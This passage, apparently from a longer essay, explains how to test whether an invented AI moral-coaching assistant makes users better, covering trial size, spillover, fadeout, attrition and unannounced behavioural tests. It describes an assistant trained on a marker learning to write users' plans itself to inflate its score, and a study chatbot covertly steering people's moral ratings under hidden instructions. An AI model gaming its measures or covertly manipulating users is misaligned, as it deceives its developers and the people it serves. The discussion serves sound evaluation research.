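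A trial with three groups can include both a placebo and a plain holdout. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025), a pilot trial with Afghan women, randomly assigned participants to an hour's chat with GPT-4, an hour's chat with a supportive listener, or a waiting list. The waiting list controls for changes that would have happened anyway, and the listener controls for the benefit of an hour's attention. But each chat group had only about 20 women, too few to detect anything but a very large difference.

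### How many people a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. For an outcome with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether someone admitted fault in their latest conflict, a good approximation is

n per group = 15.7 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average share of yes answers across the two groups and d is the difference between the groups' shares. The formula is for a trial with 80% power at the 5% level. If the assistant has no effect, such a trial will wrongly find a difference 5% of the time, and if the true difference is d, the trial will detect it 80% of the time.

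The 15.7 comes from two constants that *Statistical primer* lists for these standards, 1.960 and 0.842. The square of their sum is 7.85. The general formula in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this by p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the shares in the two groups. When the shares are close, the two terms are nearly equal, so the formula is roughly 2 × 7.85 = 15.7 times either term.

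With p = 0.43, roughly the level in the waiting-list example, detecting a difference of 14 points takes about 200 people per group. A difference of 5 points takes about 1,540, and 3 points about 4,270. The required number rises quickly as the difference shrinks because the formula divides by the square of the difference. The value of p matters much less, since p(1 − p) stays close to 0.25 when p is near 0.5.

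Low uptake increases the number of people the trial needs. If the assistant adds 5 points among people who use it but only 60% do, the company has to detect a 3-point difference between the groups, which takes nearly three times as many people as it would if everyone took part. Giving the comparison group a placebo also increases the number needed, because the difference between the groups is usually smaller. In the training of health professionals, Naqvi and colleagues report typical effects of 0.7 to 1.0 standard deviations when researchers compare teaching with no teaching, but 0.1 to 0.3 when they compare two active methods. They also advise treating published effects as upper bounds, because journals favour studies that find an effect.

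A trial just large enough to detect a difference will measure it only roughly. With 200 people per group and an observed difference of 14 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 24. The company could say with some confidence that the coaching had raised the share, but would have little idea by how much.

The formula is based on the number of people, and each person should supply one answer. Ten conflicts described by one user are less informative than one described by each of ten users, because someone who admits fault in one conflict is likely to admit it in another.

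### Users who influence the comparison group

The assistant can also affect people who don't have it, because owning up usually involves someone else. The examples so far have ignored this. Suppose Ruth has the assistant and her colleague is on the waiting list. If she takes the blame for a missed deadline and he sees that nothing terrible happens to her, he may admit his own next mistake. People on the waiting list then improve because of the assistant, and the company underestimates the assistant's effect. The company can also overestimate the effect, for instance if Ruth becomes so quick to take the blame that her colleague stops admitting his share.

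A company can limit spillover by randomising whole workplaces or households, so that people who deal with each other every day are all in the same group. It then needs more participants, because colleagues tend to resemble one another and each adds less new information. Naqvi and colleagues give the multiplier, known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of people in each workplace, and the ICC, or intracluster correlation, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between workplaces. With 20 people per workplace and an ICC of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95. To detect 14 points, the company would then need 390 people per group instead of 200, or about 20 workplaces. To detect 3 points, it would need over 400 workplaces per group.

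### Seven character programmes in 84 schools

The US Department of Education funded a trial of this kind to test whether schools could improve children's character. *Character Education Found to Fall Short in Federal Study* (Sparks, 2010) reports that researchers randomly assigned 84 schools in six states either to run one of seven programmes or to carry on as usual. They followed more than 6,000 children for three years, from third to fifth grade, and tracked 20 indicators of social and emotional competence, behaviour, academic performance and school climate. Youth Today's *report questions the value of character education* (2010) also reports that the researchers drew on interviews with students, teachers, caregivers and principals, and that the outcomes included altruism and empathy.

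The seven programmes studied in *Efficacy of Schoolwide Programs to Promote Social and Character Development* (Ruby and Doolittle, 2010) made almost no measurable difference. When the programmes were pooled and each year was analysed separately, 2 of 60 estimated effects were statistically significant, compared with about 3 expected by chance. When the programmes were analysed one at a time, 16 of 420 effects were significant, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Of those 16, 9 were beneficial and 7 harmful.

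Between 20% and 36% of teachers in the control schools also reported using activities to promote character, compared with 68% to 72% in the programme schools. Some schools were required to teach it. NYSSBA's *Study questions effectiveness of character education* (2010) notes, for example, that New York state law requires schools to teach civility, citizenship and character. The trial therefore compared more character education with less, which would shrink any effect. But this would not explain why, as Sparks reports, the schools that carried out their programmes well had no better results.

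Researchers who had worked on individual programmes disputed the conclusion. Brian Flay, who led the team for the Positive Action programme and is married to its founder, argued that effects take longer to appear in poor neighbourhoods. Mark Greenberg, who studied another of the programmes, pointed out that if 80% of children have no behaviour problems at the start, improvement is hard to see. Ruby replied that all the local teams had agreed to the sample and the design in advance, and had expected the programmes to help children in general.

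Greenberg's point has some support in the data. When Ruby and Doolittle divided the children by their initial level of risk, 41 of 270 estimates were significant, about three times as many as chance would produce. That suggests the programmes affected some children differently from others, though the count alone does not show that they helped anyone. The trial was also a much weaker test of any single programme than of all seven together, since each had an average of only 12 schools, including controls. Still, the trial is a warning to anyone selling a moral coach, because an earlier study in Hawaii had found that Positive Action improved both behaviour and academic performance, and the larger trial did not find the same.

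### Taking the assistant away

Once nearly everyone uses a product, it is hard to find new users to study. Researchers can instead ask a random group of existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, most of them mainly for productivity. One group gave up AI assistants for 14 days and the other for a single day. A browser extension blocked the main services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device. The researchers had the comparison group stop for a day, rather than not at all, to reduce demand effects and keep dropout rates similar, but more people still dropped out of the one-day group.

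Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. Two weeks after participants resumed using AI, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 who answered a follow-up survey. The 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person. Some of them said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. This is a form of spillover, since those relatives and colleagues had not agreed to take part in the study.

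Of the people in the 14-day group who completed the final survey, 81% fully complied. Dividing 0.10 by 0.81 puts the effect of full abstention at about 0.12. This probably overcorrects, because someone who sent ChatGPT one message on the ninth day still spent most of the two weeks without it.

Participants reported their own loneliness, the number of people they saw and the time they spent socialising. Only their use of AI could be checked against a record. At the follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent or time spent. This sample was smaller, and people may have cut down on other assistants. They may also have felt that they ought to be using AI less after being paid $80 to give it up for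 two weeks, and reported less use for that reason. Similar pressure could have affected the loneliness reports, where the effect is about as large as the typical demand effect in De Quidt and colleagues' experiments.

Withdrawing the assistant is a worse substitute for a holdout when the outcome is moral growth, because a person who has grown should behave the same after the assistant is gone. Suppose a random half of the invented company's users stop using it for two weeks. If they go on owning up as often as the rest, they may have grown, or the assistant may never have changed them. If they own up less, the assistant was affecting their behaviour, but only while they used it. Withdrawal can therefore show the company whether its users depend on the assistant, but to learn whether it made them better people, the company needs to compare them with people who have not yet started using it.

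### What coached users have learned to say

Users can still perform for the measure in a trial with a holdout group. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but after three months only the coached group has learned what the assistant values. Daniel, who confesses only to the software, adds as much to the 14-point lead over the placebo group as Ruth does. Leading questions from the assistant can also increase the lead. Measuring outside the product helps only partly. If the company surveys everyone about whether they owned up, coached users will know the right answer better than people on the waiting list do.

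An experiment on political honesty suggests a partial remedy. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes how researchers tested whether the threat of fact-checking would make American state legislators more truthful. Some legislators got a letter warning them about the risks of being caught in a false statement. Others got a neutral letter, which said only that researchers were studying the accuracy of politicians' statements, and the rest got no letter. The researchers could compare the two groups that got letters to separate the effect of the warning from the effect of knowing that someone was watching.

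The invented company could likewise tell its placebo users that it hopes people will own up to their mistakes, and then give them no help doing so. Both groups would then know what the company wanted to hear. But the coached group would have practised saying it for three months and would probably feel more obliged to the company, so some of the difference between the groups could still be performance.

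The company can also game a randomised trial by choosing which results to publish. A firm that had run the trial of the seven character programmes could have published the 9 beneficial effects, left out the other 411 estimates, and truthfully described each published effect as a statistically significant finding from a randomised experiment. Publicly naming a single main outcome before the trial begins makes this much harder.

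### Costs and objections

To run a holdout, the company has to collect data about people who do not use its product. It might ask 500 people on a waiting list to describe their quarrels while giving them nothing yet in return, and their answers would describe spouses and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Answering the questions may also change how people behave. Someone asked every month whether she admitted her mistakes may start admitting more of them, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

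If the assistant works, everyone in the holdout goes without a benefit. A waiting list makes this fairer, but the comparison ends once the people on it get the assistant, so measuring effects after a year means making them wait a year. But nobody can be sure beforehand that they are missing a benefit. In the schools trial, a programme called Love in a Big World improved children's altruism in its first year. By the third year that gain had disappeared, and the children felt less safe at school and were less engaged in learning than those in the control schools.

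People may object to the experiment itself. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies with 5,873 people. Participants read about someone in charge who adopted one policy for everyone, adopted another for everyone, or randomly assigned people to one or the other to see which worked better. In a case about enrolling employees in retirement plans, 19% objected to each policy and 37% to the experiment. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a randomised test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy for everyone made that complaint, although nobody had asked for consent there either.

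Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Experimentation Aversion* that these figures are misleading. Suppose 30% of people cannot eat dairy and another 30% cannot eat peanuts. Each dessert will draw objections from 30%, but an experiment that hands out one or the other at random will draw them from 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. In seven of the nine scenarios, people rated the experiment about the same as Dietvorst and colleagues estimated they would rate the policy they liked less. Meyer and colleagues do not accept that their analysis was at fault. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that a later team found the aversion when it repeated one of the original studies exactly, but not in its other studies.

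If Dietvorst and colleagues are right, a company can avoid most objections by giving neither group anything people would object to on its own. A waiting list for an optional app should easily meet that condition, provided the company tells people about the draw when they sign up. A placebo assistant is harder to defend, because people who came for help with owning up would spend three months confiding in a version designed not to help.

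## Outcomes measured after use has stopped

At the end of the invented trial, coached users admitted fault in 60% of their conflicts and placebo users in 46%. Part of that 14-point lead may come from help the assistant was still giving. When a user describes a quarrel and the assistant asks "Was any of this yours?", he may admit something he would never have thought of alone, and he may stop asking himself that question once the assistant is gone. A delayed outcome, measured weeks or months after users stop using the assistant, excludes this help.

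Delay also gives the user less reason to perform. Three months after access ends, he can no longer earn a badge or a warm reply from the assistant. He probably still remembers what the company hoped to hear, so a delayed questionnaire can still prompt some performance.

### Treating both groups alike

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), researchers at Google, worked out a clear version of this design in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They wanted to know how months of seeing different search ads change people's willingness to click on them. Comparing two groups while they see different pages does not answer this question, because the pages themselves affect how much people click. This immediate effect is often much larger than any change in habits, and it varies with the seasons and with other changes to the system. The researchers found it basically impossible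 to correct for this variation with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment instead.

The experiment starts with a pre-period, in which both groups see the same version, to check that the randomly assigned groups behave alike. For the next few months, one group sees the new version and the other keeps the old one. In the post-period, both groups see the same version again, so any difference in their behaviour beyond chance must come from what they experienced earlier. This method revealed strong long-term effects of showing many ads on smartphones, which led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

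The invented company can copy this design. Everyone keeps the plain diary for two weeks. Half then get the coaching for three months while the other half continue with the diary, and then everyone loses access to both. Three months later, the company sends everyone the same short form asking about recent conflicts, and the same software marks the answers. Researchers also waited three months to follow up users of PEACH, a personality-coaching app.

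| Invented trial | Coached group | Placebo group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coaching | 40% | 40% | 0 points |
| End of coaching | 60% | 46% | 14 points |
| Three months after access ends | 54% | 45% | 9 points |

The 9 points are better evidence of learning than the 14, because they cannot include live help. To find out why the gap shrank by 5 points, the company could also send the form in the first week after access ends. If the gap had already dropped to 9 by then, the lost points depended on the assistant's questions or rewards. If it was still 14, people learned something and later lost it.

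The company should publish the level in each group as well as the gap. If the coached users had stayed at 60% while the placebo users rose to 51%, the gap would also be 9 points, but nobody would have slipped back. The smaller gap is also harder to detect. By the sample-size formula, detecting a 9-point gap takes about 485 people per group, compared with about 200 for 14 points, and all of them have to answer the form.

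A post-period gives no results until the treatment is over. To get results sooner, Hohnhold and colleagues drew a fresh random sample each day from people who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. They compared these newcomers with people who had seen the new version all along. Both groups saw the same page, so the difference again came from what they had seen before. By tracking this difference daily, the researchers saw people's attitude to ads change quickly at first and then level off.

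This faster method works less well for a moral coach than it did for Google. The invented company could let a few people from a waiting list use the assistant for one day each and compare their admissions with those of long-standing users. But the long-standing users have had weeks to learn which sentences the software counts, so their lead would reflect both moral growth and practice at scoring. Google did not have this problem, since people searching for a plumber have little reason to impress anyone with their clicks. When users know which answers are wanted, the slower method is worth the extra time.

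### How much usually lasts

The effects of most programmes shrink after the programme ends, which researchers call fadeout. The best evidence comes from education. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) covers 87 randomised trials of programmes for children and adolescents, in subjects from reading to social and emotional skills. The average effect was 0.30 standard deviations at the end of the programme, 0.21 six to twelve months later, and 0.07 after one to two years. Even these figures may overstate the lasting effects, because the studies that reported later follow-ups had started with larger effects.

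Watts and colleagues also estimated how well an effect at the end of a programme predicts the effect on the same outcome six to twelve months later. In standard deviations, their result is

later effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × effect at the end

The formula multiplies the initial effect by 0.46, called the persistence rate, and adds 0.06. An initial effect of 0.30 standard deviations would fall to about 0.20, and an effect of 0.15 to about 0.13. Small effects keep a larger share of their size because of the constant 0.06, which covers benefits the first measurement missed. On a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the invented company's 14 points are about 0.28 standard deviations, which the formula reduces to 0.19, or roughly 9 points. The company's result after three months is therefore about what an ordinary school programme would show after six to twelve months. This comparison assumes that effects last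 as well in adults using a chatbot as in children in a classroom, which nobody has established.

*Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) reviews 86 trials with 56,662 participants. At six to twelve months, effects on social and emotional skills persisted at about the same rate as effects on cognitive skills. After one to two years, both rates were lower, and if anything the cognitive effects lasted better. *Timing Matters* (Christodoulou, Mesite and Hickey, 2025) gives the review's persistence rates as 45% at the earlier follow-up and 18% at the later one.

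Hart, Botvin and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Using experimental variation*, which estimated a programme's effects separately in 84 clusters of children. About 40% of the change in cognitive skills remained after one year and about 30% after two. The estimate for social and emotional skills was about 20% at both points, but it was too imprecise to rule out no persistence.

Some programmes have longer-lasting effects. *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes* describes REDI, an American preschool programme whose gains in vocabulary and early reading skills faded after children started elementary school, while its social and emotional benefits lasted until the end of elementary school. An earlier review of 82 school programmes in social and emotional learning, by Taylor, Oberle and colleagues (2017), found that participants were still ahead of the comparison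 groups at follow-ups between 6 months and 18 years later. This is compatible with fadeout, because Taylor and colleagues asked whether any benefit remained, while Hart and colleagues asked how much of the original benefit did.

Nobody can yet tell in advance which programmes will have lasting effects. Watts and colleagues tested features that experts often credit with lasting effects, such as a longer programme or parental involvement, and these explained very little about which effects lasted. Of the 199 effects that began above 0.20 standard deviations, only 37 had not shrunk a year later, and the researchers could see no pattern linking them. A company that says its coaching is different because it builds habits or is personal therefore still needs to test that claim.

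Fadeout may happen partly because people who missed the programme catch up. *On the mechanisms of fadeout*, an analysis of 42 studies of mathematics and reading, found support for this explanation. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs*, found that the effects of an early mathematics programme tested at many sites faded faster where children learned more in the following year. A moral coach might suffer less from catch-up than a mathematics course does, because schools eventually teach every child to count, while adults may not all learn to admit mistakes without coaching. But moral coaching also has less support afterwards, because a workplace that punishes people for admitting mistakes will discourage what the coach taught.

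### A change that lasts without being growth

If the 9 points persisted for years, they would show that the coaching had a lasting effect, but an assistant can also have lasting effects that are not moral growth.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong. Each participant rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"). After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the scenario, under hidden instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the participant had given more than 5, and for strictness if they had given less than 5. In the other four, it chatted about neutral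 matters, such as whether cats are better than dogs. After each conversation, the participant rated the scenario again, and 47 of the participants rated all eight once more after 14 to 16 days.

| What the chatbot did | Before | Straight after | 14–16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about neutral matters (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

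Two weeks after a few five-minute conversations with a chatbot, participants' ratings were about two thirds of a point more lenient where it had argued for leniency, and about one and a half points stricter where it had argued for strictness. The strictness figure comes from fewer people, the 26 returning participants who had rated any of the relevant scenarios low enough.

Teng and colleagues say that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the change between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. Some of the apparent persistence may also have other causes. For scenarios followed by neutral chat, ratings that started above 5 also fell by the follow-up, as extreme answers tend to when people answer again. Participants knew from the start that there would be a follow-up, and it used the same eight scenarios, so some may have remembered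 and repeated their last answer.

The design also lacked a control group that discussed the scenarios with a chatbot that had no aim. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and any careful conversation that raised considerations on both sides might have moderated people's views in much the same way. The immediate shifts are still hard to dismiss, since they did not appear after neutral chat, but the hidden instructions may have contributed less to them than the paper suggests.

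Even so, a company could not tell from a follow-up score alone whether an assistant had improved anyone's judgement. The direction of the push depended on which side of 5 the first rating fell, not on whether that rating was right. Whether a company wanted stricter or more forgiving users, it could have cited the follow-up and reported the ratings that moved its way as moral growth. The changes did not reliably carry over even to the closely related question of how much punishment the person in the scenario deserved, where the overall effect had disappeared by the follow-up.

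It is also unclear whether participants changed their minds for good reasons. The chatbot had instructions to raise real considerations, such as foreseeable harm or pressure from the situation, and a person may reasonably change her mind after hearing them. But it also had instructions to choose considerations that suited its aim and to hide that aim. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice this, because participants found both chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

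The invented assistant could produce a similar false sign of growth by teaching people to apologise whenever anyone was upset. The company could check for this by having independent readers pick out conflicts in which the user did nothing wrong. If coached users also apologise more in those conflicts, at least part of the 9 points comes from reflex.

### People who do not answer

Measuring a delayed outcome requires finding people months after they have stopped using the product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, which compared the companion chatbot Replika with word games, had rather good conditions for this. The researchers paid participants $110 plus weekly bonuses, reminded them to take part and interviewed them twice. Of the 183 people who enrolled, 155 completed the three weeks. The researchers invited only those 155 to a survey four weeks later, and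 133 answered, so 50 of the original 183, or 27%, are missing from the follow-up.

Suppose the invented company also loses 27% of each group, and that its 54% and 45% describe only those who answered. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each person reports one conflict. People who answered and admitted fault then make up 0.73 × 54% ≈ 39% of the whole coached group. The missing 27% would add nothing to that share if none of them admitted fault, and 27 points if all of them did. The true share is therefore between 39% and 66% for the coached group, and between 33% and 60% for the placebo group.

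If d is the difference among those who answered and m is the share missing from each group, the true difference lies between

(1 − m)d − m and (1 − m)d + m

With d = 0.09 and m = 0.27, the range runs from −20 to +34 points. Its width, 54 points, is twice the missing share, however many people take part. Without some assumption about the missing people, the company cannot tell whether its coaching helped or did harm. A 9-point difference is certain to be positive only if m is below d/(1 + d), or about 8%, and allowing for chance would lower that limit.

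The companion-chatbot trial shows how large an effect has to be to hold up whatever the people missing from the follow-up did. At the follow-up, 40 of 65 people from the word-game group said they had kept playing after the study, while 14 of 65 from the chatbot group said they had kept chatting. (These groups add up to 130, but the paper gives a total of 133.) The gap among those who answered is 40 percentage points. The paper's dropout percentages imply that 93 people started with the games and 90 with the chatbot. If none of the missing players had continued and all of the missing chatbot users had, the true gap would be about zero. If the reverse were true, it would be 58 points.

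The first of those extremes is implausible, since people who drop out of a chatbot study are unlikely all to be devoted to the chatbot. Worst-case bounds are meant to show how much of a conclusion rests on assumptions. A company can then defend milder assumptions, for instance by working out what the missing people would have to be like for its effect to disappear. If the missing placebo users admit fault as often as those who answered, the 9-point effect would disappear if the missing coached users admitted fault in only about 21% of their conflicts.

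That is far below the 54% among coached users who answered, but it is quite possible. In the earlier example of attrition, the users who left had admitted fault in only 20% of their conflicts. A user the coaching didn't help may also be embarrassed to tell his former coach, while a placebo user has nothing to be embarrassed about. The two groups can therefore lose the same number of people but different kinds of people. Comparing the starting scores of those who left and those who stayed would help, but it wouldn't show what happened to the ones who left afterwards.

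Researchers who follow up more persistently lose fewer participants. Teng and colleagues sent an email and a WhatsApp reminder, then phoned those who had not replied, and lost only 6 of 53. But their study needed people who had come to a laboratory for an hour to stay involved for two weeks. Records that build up without anyone filling in a form, such as several years of purchases, can avoid much of this loss, though only for virtues that show up in those records.

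### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

A company that updates its assistant every month will have replaced the version it tested long before the follow-up results arrive. The short-term markers that Laukkonen and colleagues propose would give developers feedback sooner. The economist Susan Athey and colleagues have a formal method, the surrogate index, for predicting late outcomes from early ones like these, which are called surrogates.

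The method needs an older set of data in which researchers observed both the early markers and the late outcome. From these they work out h(S), the average late outcome among people whose early markers had the values S. In the new trial they measure only the markers, and they estimate

late effect = average of h(S) in the treated group − average of h(S) in the comparison group

Suppose the invented company's marker is whether a user has written down, by the fourth week, what he will say to the person he wronged. Among last year's users, those who wrote a plan owned up in 60% of their conflicts six months later, and the rest in 40%. In the new trial, 70% of coached users and 40% of placebo users write a plan. The predicted share of conflicts in which users own up at six months is therefore 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% for the coached group and 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 40% = 48% for the placebo group.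 The company can thus estimate after only four weeks that the effect at six months will be 6 percentage points.

Besides random assignment, the estimate requires two assumptions. One is that the assistant affects the late outcome only through the marker, so once we know whether someone wrote a plan, knowing his group doesn't help us predict what he will do. The other is that plans predict later conduct in the new trial as they did among last year's users. Neither is certain, even when everyone acts in good faith. For example, the coaching might work by making people less afraid of their manager, which would not show up in the plans.

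Now suppose the developers reward the assistant for raising the number of plans. It learns to write the plan itself and ask the user to tap "Save". Soon every coached user has a plan, and the index predicts an effect of 12 points instead of 6, although nobody has become more likely to own up. Plans used to predict honesty because most people who took the trouble to write one meant it, but tapping "Save" takes almost no effort. Both assumptions have therefore failed. A plan no longer predicts honesty as it did last year, and its predictive value now depends on the user's group, because placebo users still write their own plans.

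Google's experience with predictions of this kind is more encouraging. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) describes a model that uses short-term measures of quality, such as ad relevance, to predict long-term changes in how people respond to ads. Google used the findings to adjust the auction that decides which ads appear. But each observation behind the model came from a long-term study, usually with about three months of treatment, and Hohnhold and colleagues also used long-term studies to evaluate the change to the auction. They left page layout changes out of the model because they found them much harder to understand. A marker that predicts well for one sort of change may fail for another, so a link between plans and honesty that held for an assistant with open questions might not hold for one with badges.

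The trials in education support a modest version of the proposal. In the study of the mathematics programme, the effect at the end strongly predicted the effect a year later. Early results are a poorer guide over longer periods. *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (Hart, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that programmes' initial effects on children's skills corresponded only loosely to their effects in adulthood, which averaged about 0.04 standard deviations.

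Developers can reasonably use short-term markers to drop versions of an assistant that show no promise. They become dangerous when developers train on them, or when the company stops running the slow follow-ups that would show whether the markers still predict long-term outcomes. A company whose marker has worked for two years has a tempting reason to skip the third year's follow-up.

### Gaming a follow-up, and what it costs

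People can prepare for a follow-up they expect. If the invented company tells users in March that it will ask about their conflicts in June, some will behave better in late May, or at least remember the phrases. Varying the date makes this harder, but users can still tell the form is a test when it arrives. Daniel, who confesses only to software, can confess to the form as easily as to the assistant.

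The company could also bias the results. It could send former users a cheerful message a week before the follow-up form, reminding them how far they have come, which would restore some of the help that the delay was meant to remove. Staff could phone satisfied users three times and disappointed ones once. If the company runs follow-ups at one, three and six months, it could publish the last one that still looks good. To prevent this, it would have to announce before the trial starts when the main follow-up will take place and how it will treat missing participants. It would also have to give both groups the same reminders, preferably sent by someone who does not know who was in which group.

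A follow-up study also has to check that people actually stopped using the assistant. In the companion-chatbot trial, 14 of the 65 respondents in the chatbot group kept using Replika after the study, and 6 were still using it four weeks later. Former users of the invented assistant could also ask any general chatbot to coach them through their quarrels. A lasting difference between the groups might then mean that people had learned to look for coaching elsewhere.

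The delay also puts the privacy of the people in the study at risk. The company cannot make its records anonymous when access ends, because it still has to contact each person and match their answer to the right group. For months it holds a list that connects names and phone numbers to a moral coaching service, and possibly to accounts of what people did wrong. It can reduce the risk by deleting the conversations when access ends and having an outside body keep the contact list, since comparing two groups requires only each person's group and final answer. But it would then lose the starting scores that help it judge who dropped out. Repeatedly contacting people who have stopped replying narrows the bounds, but some of them stopped because they wanted nothing more to do with the company.

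## Tests the user does not know about

Users can recognise a follow-up form as a test even months after the coaching. An unannounced test gives them a chance to act well or badly without knowing that researchers are recording what they do as an outcome.

Psychologists usually stage these tests with actors. Mascaro, Florian and colleagues (2020), in *Ways of Knowing Compassion*, consider this perhaps the best way to study helping in lifelike conditions, because it records what people do rather than what they remember or believe about themselves. In the staged test closest to what a virtue-promoting assistant would need, participants had first trained with an app for three weeks.

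### The woman on crutches

*Mindfulness and Compassion* (Lim, Condon and DeSteno, 2015) tested whether meditating with an app makes people more willing to relieve a stranger's discomfort. The researchers recruited 69 students at Northeastern University for what they described as an experiment on mind training and cognitive skills, and randomly assigned each student to the meditation app Headspace or to Lumosity's brain-training games. Both groups had three weeks to complete 14 sessions of 10 to 12 minutes, and the researchers checked the accounts daily to see who was keeping up.

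Each student then came to the laboratory alone, expecting tests of cognitive ability. Two men, both actors, were sitting on two of the three chairs in the waiting area, so the student took the third. A minute later a woman came round the corner on crutches, wearing a large walking boot and wincing. She stopped beside the chairs, sighed and leaned against the wall. The two men ignored her, as the researchers had trained them to, and one of them started a timer. The researchers counted it as help if the student offered her the seat within two minutes.

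Ten of the 27 meditators did so (37%), compared with 4 of the 29 students who had played the games (14%).

Nothing about the scene marked it as part of the study. It took place in a public hallway that many laboratories used, before the tests the students thought they had come for. The Headspace sessions taught students to attend to the breath and the body and never mentioned compassion. Lim and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, since students who take a course that urges them to care about suffering can guess what the researchers hope to see. The invented company cannot take this precaution because its assistant talks about owning up all the time. Its users will recognise a test of owning up much sooner than Headspace users would recognise a test of kindness.

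Lumosity served the same purpose as a placebo assistant, giving the comparison group a daily task of similar length. Brain games could have distorted the result by making people less considerate, but 14% of players helped, close to the 16% that an earlier experiment found among people on a waiting list. The gap therefore seems to come from meditators helping more.

Researchers often explain a deception to each participant as they leave, but Lim and colleagues emailed their explanation only after the whole study had ended. All their participants came from one pool of undergraduates, so a student who learned early that the crutches were a prop could have told a classmate who had yet to take part.

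### How much depends on one student

If meditation had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time, just under the conventional limit of 5%. If one of the ten helpful meditators had stayed seated, the figure would be about 8%. Fisher's exact test, which statisticians often prefer for small counts, gives about 6.5% for the actual result. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 1 to 45 percentage points.

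With fewer than 30 people in each group, the gap had to be roughly 23 points or more to be statistically significant, and the observed gap was 23 points. If the true effect is smaller, a trial of this size can produce a significant result only by overestimating it.

The analysis also covers only 56 of the 69 students who enrolled. Six dropped out, and the researchers removed seven more who completed fewer than 12 of the 14 sessions. The paper does not report which groups these 13 people were in. Leaving out people who did not keep up can bias the comparison, as it did with the invented assistant's non-users. Suppose seven of the 13 were meditators who would have stayed seated, and the other six were players, one of whom would have stood up. Then 10 of 34 meditators (29%) would have stood, against 5 of 35 players (14%), and a gap of that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time.

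### Repeating the test

Condon, DeSteno and two colleagues first used the scene in an experiment published in 2013. Their participants took eight weeks of meditation classes with a Tibetan Buddhist lama or stayed on a waiting list. Ten of the 20 meditators gave up their seat, compared with 3 of the 19 people on the waiting list. The actors did not know who had meditated, which matters because an informed actor might sigh louder for some people than for others. Lim and colleagues do not mention such a safeguard in their paper. But in the 2013 experiment, 26 of the 67 people recruited dropped out before the training ended, a far greater loss than in the Headspace trial.

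The lama was one of the paper's authors. *The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) reviewed 22 articles on randomised trials of meditation, including the one by Lim and colleagues, and found that it was common for the teacher to be an author. The review graded 61% of the studies as weak, a third as moderate and none as strong, and only two had checked for problems such as demand effects. When the studies that reported enough data were combined, meditation significantly increased compassion only where the teacher was also an author, and only where the comparison group was a waiting list.

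These contrasts are less of a problem than they sound, because the estimated effect was almost the same whether the comparison group waited (a correlation of 0.36) or did something else (0.37, though this estimate was much less certain). The difference between types of measure matters more here. The effect on compassion was 0.43 on questionnaires and 0.27 on behavioural measures. People putting on compassion for the measure would produce a gap in that direction, since ticking a box is easier than giving something up, but the gap could also be chance.

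Berry (2017), in *Bridging the empathy gap*, ran a stricter version at Virginia Commonwealth University with 79 white women, most of them graduate students. Half received four 20-minute sessions of mindfulness training. The rest received a sham, in which an instructor told them every few minutes to take deep breaths "as we sit in meditation". Everyone in both groups reported feeling that they were meditating, and the groups expected equal benefits. Berry also tested each woman before and after the training, using a different scene each time. In one scene, a Black person on crutches needed a seat, and in the other, a Black experimenter dropped a stack of papers.

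| Experiment | Comparison group | Helped after training | Helped in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condon and others | Waiting list | 50% | 16% |
| Lim and colleagues | Brain-training games | 37% | 14% |
| Berry | Sham meditation | 79% | 57% |

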